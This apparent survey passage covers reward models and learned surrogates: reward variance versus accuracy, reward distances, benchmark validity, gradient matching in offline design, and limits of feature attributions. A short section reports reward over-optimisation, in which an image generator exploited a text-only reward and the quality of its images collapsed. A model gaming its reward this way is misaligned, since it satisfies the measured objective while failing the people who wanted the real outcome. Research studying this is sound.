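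In practice, an engineer would have to calculate the weights from a preliminary reward model. Higuchi and colleagues show that this adds another factor to the bound, because the preliminary model can concentrate the weight on a narrow region that it scores highly. They also find that a smaller b favours high-reward answers more strongly but amplifies the errors in the learned reward, so the best value depends on how much data there is.

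### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

People usually judge reward models by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Accuracy checks the sign of each finite difference, whereas the policy gradient also depends on its size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the consequences using reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's answers to a prompt:

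reward variance = ½ · average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

If the reward variance is small, the policy's gradient is small too. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as (reward variance)^(−1/3).

For example, suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and learned scores of 0, 0.01 and 1, so the learned scores rank them perfectly. If the policy chooses equally between the first two answers and almost never gives the third, the learned scores have a variance of 0.000025, compared with 0.0625 for the true rewards. This makes the lower bound on training time about 14 times as high. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow for this reason, while training with a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest.

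The researchers used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, varying the share of "on-policy" comparisons, in which the policy had generated the answers. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

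| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed version of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each one. Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, however, the policies trained on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

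After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from very few reward models. One of them, the squeezed model, was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and including it helps make the correlation with accuracy negative.

High variance was not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise by as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because a reward model's variance depends on which answers the policy gives.

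These results are about training speed, so they don't contradict Fluri and colleagues, who assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. For best-of-N sampling, which uses no gradient, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Distances between reward functions

Instead of accuracy, one can measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one. The ordinary squared distance can be badly misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better, and that a reward with values near zero is close to its negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

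Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. It gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. Over a whole run these terms cancel, apart from one that depends on the starting state. If a chatbot gives a single answer and Φ is zero at the end, shaping subtracts the same amount from every answer to a prompt. This is exactly the change that Bradley-Terry fitting cannot detect.

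*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that ignores these changes. It first converts each reward to a standard form without shaping, then computes

√((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards. The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites. In the example with A and C, the true reward prefers A and the learned one prefers C, so the correlation is −1 and the EPIC distance is 1, the maximum, even though the average error is only 0.011.

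With more answers, EPIC depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose we add an answer B that is as common as A and whose true reward and learned score are both 0. The distance is 0.31 if the answers are weighted by their probability under the reference policy, and 0.95 if they are weighted equally. But giving weight to rare cases has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. It proposes a variant, DARD, that accounts for which transitions the environment allows.

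Skalse and colleagues developed STARC, a family of distances with stronger guarantees than EPIC. STARC also ignores changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average, and it rescales each reward before the comparison. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so this regret is low if and only if the distance is small. EPIC provides neither bound when regret is scaled by the range of returns that policies can achieve.

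Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. The distances were harder to estimate in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states. The STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0 but was estimated at about 0.9, although the distances still put the rewards in the expected order.

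All these distances require the true reward, or a trusted substitute, on the cases they compare. A chatbot developer has ratings for only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the guarantees do not extend to new answers that a newly trained policy might produce.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks of answers with known rankings. For most of its prompts, RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their performance in best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding and other tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87. Best-of-N sampling is close to the benchmark task, since in both the reward model chooses from a fixed set of answers.

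The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. In training runs with 17 reward models, it identified the weakest, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore barely improved the policy. Razin and colleagues likewise found that no single ranking of reward models suits every policy.

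Benchmark scores predict the results of optimisation less well for tasks that depend on an individual user's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and the best had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

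On one benchmark, for 59 per cent of its correct choices, RRM-32B gave a reason that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. For example, when someone is upset about a failed presentation, a model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. Such a model may misjudge what happens when a policy adds bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

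| Measure of the reward model | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score (Malik and colleagues) | Best-of-16 performance | 0.87 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* score | Best-of-N performance | 0.26 (rank correlation) |
| *Personalized RewardBench* score | Performance after PPO | 0.37 (rank correlation) |
| Share of correct choices (Lai and colleagues) | Performance after RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
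| Share of correct choices with matching reasons (Lai and colleagues) | Performance after RLHF | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The last row covers only a small group of reward models, and Lai and colleagues had trained some of them to give matching reasons. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged the matches. A written reason may also differ from what determined the choice. A more direct check would be to add the bullet points, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and measure how much the score changes.

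## Objectives climbed by following the surrogate's gradient

Training a chatbot against a reward model uses only the scores of finished answers. In other problems, the optimiser differentiates the learned score with respect to the design, image or action it is trying to improve, so the surrogate's derivative determines the next step.

A common case is offline optimisation. An engineer has a fixed set of past designs with measured scores, such as materials and the temperatures at which they become superconducting, and cannot afford new measurements. The engineer fits a surrogate g to the scores and improves a design x by repeating

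x ← x + s·∇g(x)

for m steps, where s is the step size.

The rippled surrogate x + 0.01 sin(200x) is a good reward model for a true reward of x, but it fails under gradient ascent. Starting from x = 0 and taking 1,000 steps of size 0.001, gradient ascent on the true reward reaches x = 1. On the surrogate, it gets stuck at x = 0.0105, near the top of the first ripple.

### A bound on the loss

Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, bound the damage that a wrong gradient can do. Suppose the true objective f has a slope of at most L and a curvature of at most M, and let e be the largest distance between ∇f and ∇g at any input. Start two searches at the same design, one following ∇f and the other ∇g. After m steps, the true scores of the two final designs differ by at most

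m·s·L·(1 + sM)^(m−1)·e

The proof changes one path into the other a step at a time, using intermediate paths that follow ∇g for the first k steps and ∇f for the rest. Increasing k by 1 changes the gradient used in a single step, which moves the path by at most s·e. Both versions then follow ∇f, and each remaining step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + sM, because the true gradients at two points a distance D apart differ by at most M·D. At most m − 1 steps remain, so the final designs are at most s·e·(1 + sM)^(m−1) apart, and their scores differ by at most L times that. Going from k = 0 to k = m takes m such changes, which gives the bound.

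With m = 50, s = 0.02 and L = M = 1, the bound is 1.02^49 ≈ 2.6 times the gradient error. This bound is slightly loose because a change late in the path has few steps left to grow. Counting the remaining steps exactly reduces the factor to 1.7.

Curvature matters much more. With M = 10 and the other values unchanged, the factor is about 7,600, because on a sharply curved objective, paths from two nearby designs can climb towards different peaks. If the objective is a single smooth hill that never curves upward, small steps never move two paths farther apart, and the factor falls to 1.

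The earlier bound for slopes matched along a whole path had no curvature term, but it limited the error in the surrogate's predicted improvement along its own path. The present bound limits how far that path falls short of another.

A small e therefore guarantees a result nearly as good as that of true gradient ascent from the same start, though true gradient ascent may itself end on a poor local peak. Hoang and colleagues point out that the bound is also tiny when the search barely moves, which improves nothing. The theorem uses the largest gradient error over the whole input space, although they describe the bound as depending on how well the surrogate matches the gradient on the offline data. No finite data set can limit that largest error without further assumptions.

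A large e does not imply failure either. The surrogate 2f has a gradient error as large as the true gradient, but its gradient points in the same direction and only makes each step twice as long.

### Fitting a gradient that nobody has observed

The data contain scores but no gradients. MATCH-OPT, the training method that Hoang and colleagues propose, gets around this by using the fact that the slopes along a line add up to the change in value between its ends. For two designs x and x′ in the data, the method penalises

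[f(x′) − f(x) − ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + t(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dt]²

It approximates the integral from the surrogate's gradients at six evenly spaced points on the line. To choose the pairs, it sorts the designs into bins by score, draws one from each bin, and pairs neighbours in order of increasing score. The full loss also includes the squared output error at the same designs.

Calculated exactly, the integral is just g(x′) − g(x), as an appendix to the paper notes. The penalty is therefore the squared intervention error for replacing one known design with another. If the pairs are independent random draws from the data, its average is

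2 · [average of h² − (average of h)²]

where h = f − g is the output gap. This is twice the ordinary squared error after removing any constant offset, and a constant offset has no effect on gradient ascent. On random pairs, then, exact "gradient matching" has the same goal as regression. Any advantage has to come from the choice of pairs, the approximate integral or the details of training and search.

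Hoang and colleagues argue that lowering this loss also lowers the steepest slope of the output gap. The ripple is a counterexample because its loss is tiny but its slope error reaches 2.

### Results on design problems

MATCH-OPT was tested on six tasks from Design-Bench, a standard collection of offline design problems. Each method proposed 128 designs. The table shows the true score of each method's best design, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best design in a larger hidden data set.

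| Task | Gradient ascent on a regression surrogate | MATCH-OPT without output loss | MATCH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.271 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 0.780 | 1.172 | 1.572 |
| Superconductor | 0.699 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA sequence) | 0.954 | 0.941 | 0.977 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA sequence) | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.924 |

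MATCH-OPT had the best average rank of ten methods, at 2.8. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that uses no derivatives, came second at 3.7. MATCH-OPT also came first, with an average rank of 3.5, when the methods were judged by the median of the 128 designs instead of the best.

Adding the output loss helped on four of the six tasks. Some of the differences are small, and the large one on Hopper is uncertain because MATCH-OPT's score there had a standard deviation of 0.32 over four runs. In the ablation, as Hoang and colleagues describe it, the version without the output loss also used random pairs instead of uphill sequences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output loss.

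The jump from 0.271 to 0.924 on Ant is therefore puzzling. With random pairs, the exact loss differs from regression only in ignoring the offset, so it can hardly explain such a large gain. The approximate integral might explain it, because it depends on the surrogate's gradients at points between the data. Differences in training or search between the two methods might also explain it. An ablation with only the output loss, on the same designs and with the same search, would have helped settle this.

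In a smaller test, Hoang and colleagues could measure gradient error directly because they knew the objective, the standard four-dimensional Shekel function. They drew training inputs from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate. On test inputs from the same distribution, MATCH-OPT and regression had equal gradient errors. MATCH-OPT's errors were smaller when the test variance was 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1, and its advantage grew as the variance shrank.

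The narrower test distributions are described as out-of-distribution, but their inputs lie near the centre of the training data. At a variance of 0.1, a typical test input is about 0.6 from the centre, and only about 2 per cent of training inputs are that close. The test therefore shows better gradients in a thinly sampled region surrounded by training data. A search for designs better than any known usually has to go outside the region the data covers, which is a harder problem.

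### Comparing neighbours

Pairs of nearby designs give more information about slopes. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, compare each input only with its nearest neighbours and penalise

|[f(x) − f(x′)] − [g(x) − g(x′)]|

When x and x′ are close, this is approximately the size of (J_f − J_g)(x − x′). Its average over neighbours in all directions is proportional to the size of the Jacobian error, J_f − J_g.

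The choice of pairs matters because taking differences between neighbours cancels slowly varying errors but not sharp ones. Suppose the output gap is 0.1 sin(x) + 0.01 sin(200x). The second term contributes 1 per cent of the average squared difference over random pairs, but more than 99 per cent over pairs half its wavelength apart. Training on neighbours directs the surrogate's limited capacity towards the errors that distort gradients, provided that the data are dense enough for neighbours to be close.

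Momeni and colleagues run the real system at each step of the search to get the true output, and use the surrogate only for the gradient. On a simulated network of oscillators, 200 steps reduced the error to 0.131 with an ordinary regression surrogate, 0.081 with their surrogate and 0.048 with the exact gradient. On a circuit-design task, where higher scores are better, the regression surrogate reached 8.86 and theirs reached 9.62. These results are better evidence for derivative matching than the Design-Bench results, because the loss is local and the method also reduced the measured gradient error on the oscillator task. However, that task's inputs had only seven or ten dimensions.

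### Order, smoothness and small data sets

Other researchers have improved offline optimisation without trying to match slopes. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, argue that a surrogate only needs to put designs in the right order. They trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each and tested them on high-scoring designs left out of the training data. A low squared error on those designs hardly predicted a good final design, with rank correlations of 0.23 on D'Kitty and −0.24 on TF-Bind-8. A measure of how well the surrogate picked out the top designs was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.52 respectively.

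This is evidence against output matching, but not against derivative matching. If a surrogate preserves the order perfectly because g = u(f) for some smooth increasing function u, the chain rule gives

∇g = u′(f)·∇f

so its gradient points in the true direction wherever u′ is positive, and only the length can be wrong. An imperfect order guarantees much less. The rippled surrogate correctly orders any two points more than 0.02 apart and still traps gradient ascent. The ranking loss in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) depends only on differences between the surrogate's outputs, like the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, so it has the same blind spot when the compared designs are far apart.

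In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a pure regulariser, a penalty that favours some surrogates over others without using further information about the objective. They penalised "sharpness", the largest change in the surrogate's average output when its weights move by a small distance ρ. To first order, this equals ρ times the length of the gradient of the average output with respect to the weights.

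Despite its similar name, this penalty has little to do with derivative matching. For a linear surrogate w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x, so the penalty does not depend on w, the slope a search would follow. Adding the penalty to existing methods still improved their results by up to 9.6 per cent, so better designs alone are not evidence that a surrogate has learned better slopes.

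Several of MATCH-OPT's developers later reported that it does poorly when data are scarce, as they often are in practice. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, gave ten methods only the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of each data set. MATCH-OPT's average rank was 6.9, behind plain gradient ascent on a regression surrogate at 5.2. It beat plain gradient ascent on both robot-body tasks but lost on all four tasks that involved DNA or RNA sequences. The search must first turn such sequences into continuous numbers, and slopes in that space may mean little, as with token embeddings.

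The remedy, OptBias, creates extra training data. It fits smooth random functions, called Gaussian processes, to the few real designs and follows each function uphill and downhill to generate sequences of artificial designs. It then applies the MATCH-OPT loss to these sequences to find initial weights that adapt quickly to a new function, and trains on the real data afterward. OptBias had an average rank of 1.3.

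Fadhel and colleagues also tried ordinary training on all the artificial functions at once. The Ant score fell from 0.960 to 0.884 and the TF-Bind-8 score from 0.945 to 0.438. On TF-Bind-8 and the three RNA tasks, the scores were identical to MATCH-OPT's to three decimal places and barely varied between runs, which suggests that the search ended at the same few designs. Replacing the uphill and downhill sequences with artificial data near the real designs made results worse on five of the six tasks. Both ablations kept the gradient-matching loss, so they support the choice of artificial data and training procedure but don't show whether an output loss would have worked just as well.

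### Critics with correct action gradients

The case for derivative matching is stronger when the gradient targets contain information that the outputs lack. In robot control, for example, a network called the actor chooses an action a in each state s, and a second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward Q(s, a). In one family of methods, the actor improves by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, and this update does not use the critic's output.

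D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, prove that the error in the actor's training gradient is at most

K/(1 − γ) · average size of the error in the critic's action gradient

where K limits how fast the actor's choices change with its parameters and γ is the discount on future reward. Unlike the bound for offline designs, this one averages over the states that the actor visits, so a bad gradient in a place it never goes does no harm. The constant can still be large: with γ = 0.99, it is 100K.

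Critics usually learn by reducing the temporal-difference error

δ = r(s, a) + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the actor's choice there. D'Oro and Jaśkowski instead minimise

|∇_a δ| + 0.2·|δ|

The gradient has to account for how the action affects the next state, so they also train a differentiable model of the environment. Training with the gradient term alone got stuck in useless solutions, for reasons they could not identify. They kept an output term, as MATCH-OPT does.

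Their main baseline, Dyna-TD3, used the same environment model, actor and number of updates, and differed only in training the critic on δ alone, which makes this the cleanest ablation among these studies. On simulated robots, the critic with gradient targets led to learning at least as fast as the baseline in every environment, over five runs each. The gradient term also adds information about how the environment model and the reward function respond to a change of action. However, the targets are only as good as that model. The baseline learned too, so a critic trained on values alone must pick up usable gradients.

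### Image generators trained on a reward

Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, estimate a gradient for training an image generator without differentiating the reward. Training needs to know how a change partway through the generation steps would affect the final reward. For each partial image, they compare a group of finished images z_j with rewards r_j and fit a slope u by minimising

Σ_j [(r_j − r̄ − u·(z_j − z̄)) / |z_j − z̄|]² + 0.3·|u|²

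where z̄ and r̄ are a reference image and its reward, or the averages of a group. This amounts to a small linear surrogate for the reward, fitted to differences in output, whose slope then directs the update. The last term is a regulariser that keeps the slope from becoming too large.

Training the generator SD3.5-Medium on five rewards together matched or beat an earlier method, DiffusionNFT, on seven of eight measures. It took 404 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 2,000 or more for DiffusionNFT. With a single reward, training reached the same scores 2.1 to 6.7 times as fast.

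The estimated gradients were nevertheless far from exact. For PickScore, a learned model of which images people prefer, Wang and Pang could compute the real gradient. After 200 updates, a slope fitted to differences between finished images had an average cosine similarity of 0.107 with the real gradient, compared with 0.009 for a slope fitted to differences between partial images. At 0.107, a small step along the estimated gradient raises the score about a tenth as much as an equal step along the real one. The estimate is still much better than a random direction in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, and training averages over many such estimates.

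Another ablation is harder to reconcile with the idea that more faithful derivatives are always better. The fitted slope describes changes to the finished image, so the chain rule requires carrying it back through the remaining generation steps before applying it to a partial image. Wang and Pang usually skip this step. When they included it and kept the size of each update the same, PickScore reached 23.18 after 69 updates, compared with 23.48 without it, and each update required 2.1 times as much computation. Rounding may partly explain the lower score, because at the earliest generation step the direction carried back had a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with a more precise calculation. Carrying a noisy slope through many steps can also amplify its errors.

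The best distance between the compared images depended on the reward. For PickScore, which varies smoothly, small variations on one image worked better than independent images, scoring 23.78 versus 23.18 after 112 GPU-hours. Independent images worked better for GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects and often stays constant under small changes. After 28 GPU-hours, they scored 0.92, while small variations scored at most 0.85 and the smallest made training collapse to about 0.30. The exact derivative of a reward like GenEval is zero almost everywhere, so matching it would be useless, and only larger differences between images show which changes raise the reward.

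Optimizing an objective efficiently can also produce unwanted results. When Wang and Pang rewarded only correctly rendered text, the text score rose from 0.59 to 0.98, but many images became large letters on a flat background. GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.15 and PickScore from 22.34 to 20.32. A more accurate gradient would not have helped, because the problem was the reward. Adding a penalty for falling below a minimum image quality, measured partly by PickScore, raised PickScore to 22.17 and GenEval to 0.51, with a text score of 0.97.

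## Local explanations as small surrogates

Wang and Pang fitted a linear surrogate to each group of images only to get a slope for the next update. Local explanations are the same kind of surrogate, fitted near a single input, but a person reads the slopes. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that her short credit history counted most against her, she will probably conclude that a longer history would have helped, which is a claim about an intervention on the bank's model.

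### How the common methods work

The simplest explanation of a model f at an input x is the gradient, ∇f(x). SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of x. LIME runs the model on altered copies of x and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to x. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses C-LIME, a simpler version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to every feature and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares.

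Integrated gradients and SHAP compare x with a baseline input x₀, such as an all-black image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from x₀ to x, then multiplies each entry by the distance that feature moved:

a_j = (x_j − x₀_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x₀ + t(x − x₀)) dt

SHAP switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages these changes over all possible orders. It often also averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. With both methods, the feature attributions add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness.

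Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1, and returning either feature to its baseline reduces it to 0. SHAP gives each feature an attribution of ½ because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input, and in each order the second switch produces the whole increase in output. Integrated gradients also gives ½ to each. Reading these attributions as the effect of removing one feature would understate that effect by half. The gradient is 1 for each feature, which happens to equal the effect of removing it.

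Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear surrogate by minimising an average error over altered copies of x. The methods differ in how they alter x and in which error they minimise.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Derivatives |
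| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | x times a random fraction between 0 and 1 | Derivatives |
| Gradient × input | x times a fraction that approaches 1 | Derivatives |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness to x | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP (a way to compute SHAP) | x with random features set to zero, weighted by a formula from game theory | Outputs |
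| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | Changes in output |

They also prove that the derivative error is zero only if the surrogate equals the model, up to a constant, throughout the neighbourhood. A linear surrogate can do this only where the model is itself linear. If the model curves, neither the output error nor the derivative error can reach zero, and the slope that minimises one might not minimise the other.

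### Why the two criteria can give the same slope

With Gaussian noise, they are smallest at exactly the same slope. Let ξ be noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. Output matching chooses a constant c and a slope w to minimise

average of [f(x + ξ) − c − w·ξ]²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (1/σ²) · average of f(x + ξ)ξ

The constant drops out because ξ averages to zero. Now write the average as an integral over the bell curve p(ξ), whose gradient is −ξp(ξ)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f:

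(1/σ²) ∫ f(x + ξ) ξ p(ξ) dξ = −∫ f(x + ξ) ∇p(ξ) dξ = ∫ ∇f(x + ξ) p(ξ) dξ

The least-squares slope is therefore the average gradient. Derivative matching minimises the average of |∇f(x + ξ) − w|², and the w that does this is also the average gradient. Agarwal and colleagues proved this equality for C-LIME and SmoothGrad, and Han and colleagues gave a second proof.

The same argument applies to intervention error. If we replace c with f(x), the first formula becomes the average squared intervention error for a step of ξ. The constant has no effect on w, so the best slope is unchanged. For a linear surrogate and Gaussian noise, all three standards therefore give the same explanation.

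That explanation can still be badly wrong about a particular step. For example, f(x) = x³ has derivative 3x², so its average gradient around x = 0 is 3σ².

| Noise | Slope | Predicted change for a step of 0.1 | Predicted change for a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| None (plain gradient) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True change | | 0.001 | 1 |

With σ = 1, the slope is three times too steep for a step of 1, because steps of 2 or more strongly influence the fit. A step of 2 changes the output by 8, or 4 per unit. The slope would be right for a step of 1 if σ were about 0.58.

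If the noise is not Gaussian, the criteria can disagree. With noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, derivative matching gives the cubic a slope of 1 and output matching gives 0.6. The choice of neighbourhood matters much more here than the choice of criterion, since the slope changes a hundredfold between σ = 0.1 and σ = 1.

A wider neighbourhood can also remove unwanted detail. For example, averaging the slope of the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(200x) over noise with σ = 0.02 gives a value within 0.001 of 1 everywhere.

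The equality holds for averages over infinitely many noisy copies, and SmoothGrad approaches that limit faster than C-LIME. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number C-LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. C-LIME's bound also rises steeply as the noise shrinks, because the method has to infer a slope from smaller differences in output. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. C-LIME has the advantage of working without access to the model's weights.

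### No neighbourhood suits every intervention

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem about the dependence on the neighbourhood. The simple model that best approximates f over all inputs has some largest error, d. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation does worst and build a neighbourhood that stretches from x to that input. For the cubic between −1 and 1, the best line is 0.75x, which is wrong by up to 0.25. Every linear explanation of the cubic is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere in that range.

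To test the idea, they trained a small network to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 features, such as health spending and immunisation rates. They used several methods to explain its predictions for 100 test inputs, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, altering these features should hardly change the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

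The methods grouped by the neighbourhood they use rather than by whether they match outputs or derivatives. Integrated gradients matches derivatives, yet it grouped with LIME and KernelSHAP, which match outputs. However, curvature may have little to do with this result. The network's squared error was only about 16 per cent lower than that of a linear regression, so the network may have been nearly linear. For a linear model with weights w, the five methods that did best at zeroing return w_j·x_j for each feature, which is exactly the effect of setting the feature to zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient return w_j, which is the effect of adding 1 to the feature. The same split would therefore appear even if the model were perfectly linear.

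Switching features off can also miss an effect entirely. If f(x) = sin(πx) and x = 1, the output is 0, and it is still 0 when the feature is set to zero. LIME, SHAP and occlusion would all assign the feature zero influence, but the slope at x is about −3.14.

### What an explanation rules out

An explanation could be correct and still give its reader no information about any other input. Günther and colleagues make this precise in the November 2026 version of their paper. They start with the set of all models the reader considers possible. Learning the prediction f(x) removes some of these models, and learning the explanation may remove more. They then draw a random sample of other inputs and list every combination of predictions the remaining models could make on it. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, learning it shortens that list.

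This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around x, as long as a random input has some chance of landing there.

If the reader knows that the model is linear, they can use f(x) and the gradient at x to predict its output at any other input. But if they know only that the model is within some small distance of a linear one, as x + 0.01 sin(200x) is, the gradient gives no information about its outputs at other inputs. For any finite sample of those inputs, we can change the model only in a region around x too small to contain any of them, and so give it any gradient at x without changing the sampled predictions.

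The same construction works for all differentiable functions, for all polynomials, and even for functions whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit. If the curvature is also limited, the gradient at x is informative about nearby points, because the slope can change only slowly. When the curvature is at most B, the earlier bound shows that the gradient predicts the effect of a step of length r to within (B/2)r².

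Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual: an input that gets a different decision | Differentiable functions; trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
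| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the closest | None of these classes | Differentiable functions; trees of any depth |

SHAP can fail to reveal how a model behaves far from x, even though, unlike a gradient, it depends on the model's outputs there. Apart from the average output, it depends only on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can give any predictions at a finite sample of other inputs without changing its outputs at the inputs that share a value with x. SHAP fails in this way even for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though it correctly reports each feature's contribution to f(x) for these models.

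The closest counterfactual is informative because every input nearer to x must get the same decision as x. In practice, search programs return a nearby input with a different decision but do not guarantee that it is the closest. In settings where a single gradient, SHAP explanation or ordinary counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of them is also uninformative.

These theorems concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Someone who believes that training rarely produces wild functions could still use a gradient as imperfect evidence. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future work, and they accept that explanations are useful for exploring data or debugging code. They focus on legal and safety-critical uses, where people need to rely on the conclusion.

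### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions predict the effect of changing a feature. For a model with one feature, f(x) = 3x − 2x², an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0) = 1. The attribution is positive even though the slope at x = 1 is −1, so someone who took it to mean that a higher x gives a higher output would be wrong. Raising x to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.88.

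Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and also "linear", meaning that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone has to decide from an attribution whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let p be the chance that their rule is right for the rising model on which it does worst, and q the same for falling models. The theorem states that

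p + q ≤ 1

which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof relies on a model being free to behave differently outside the window of interest. A model that rises near x and another that falls near x can be given the same attribution by changing their values outside the window. This requires the baseline to include values outside the window, and the set of possible models to include simple piecewise linear functions, as the set of moderately sized ReLU networks does. The proof does not apply if the model is known to be linear.

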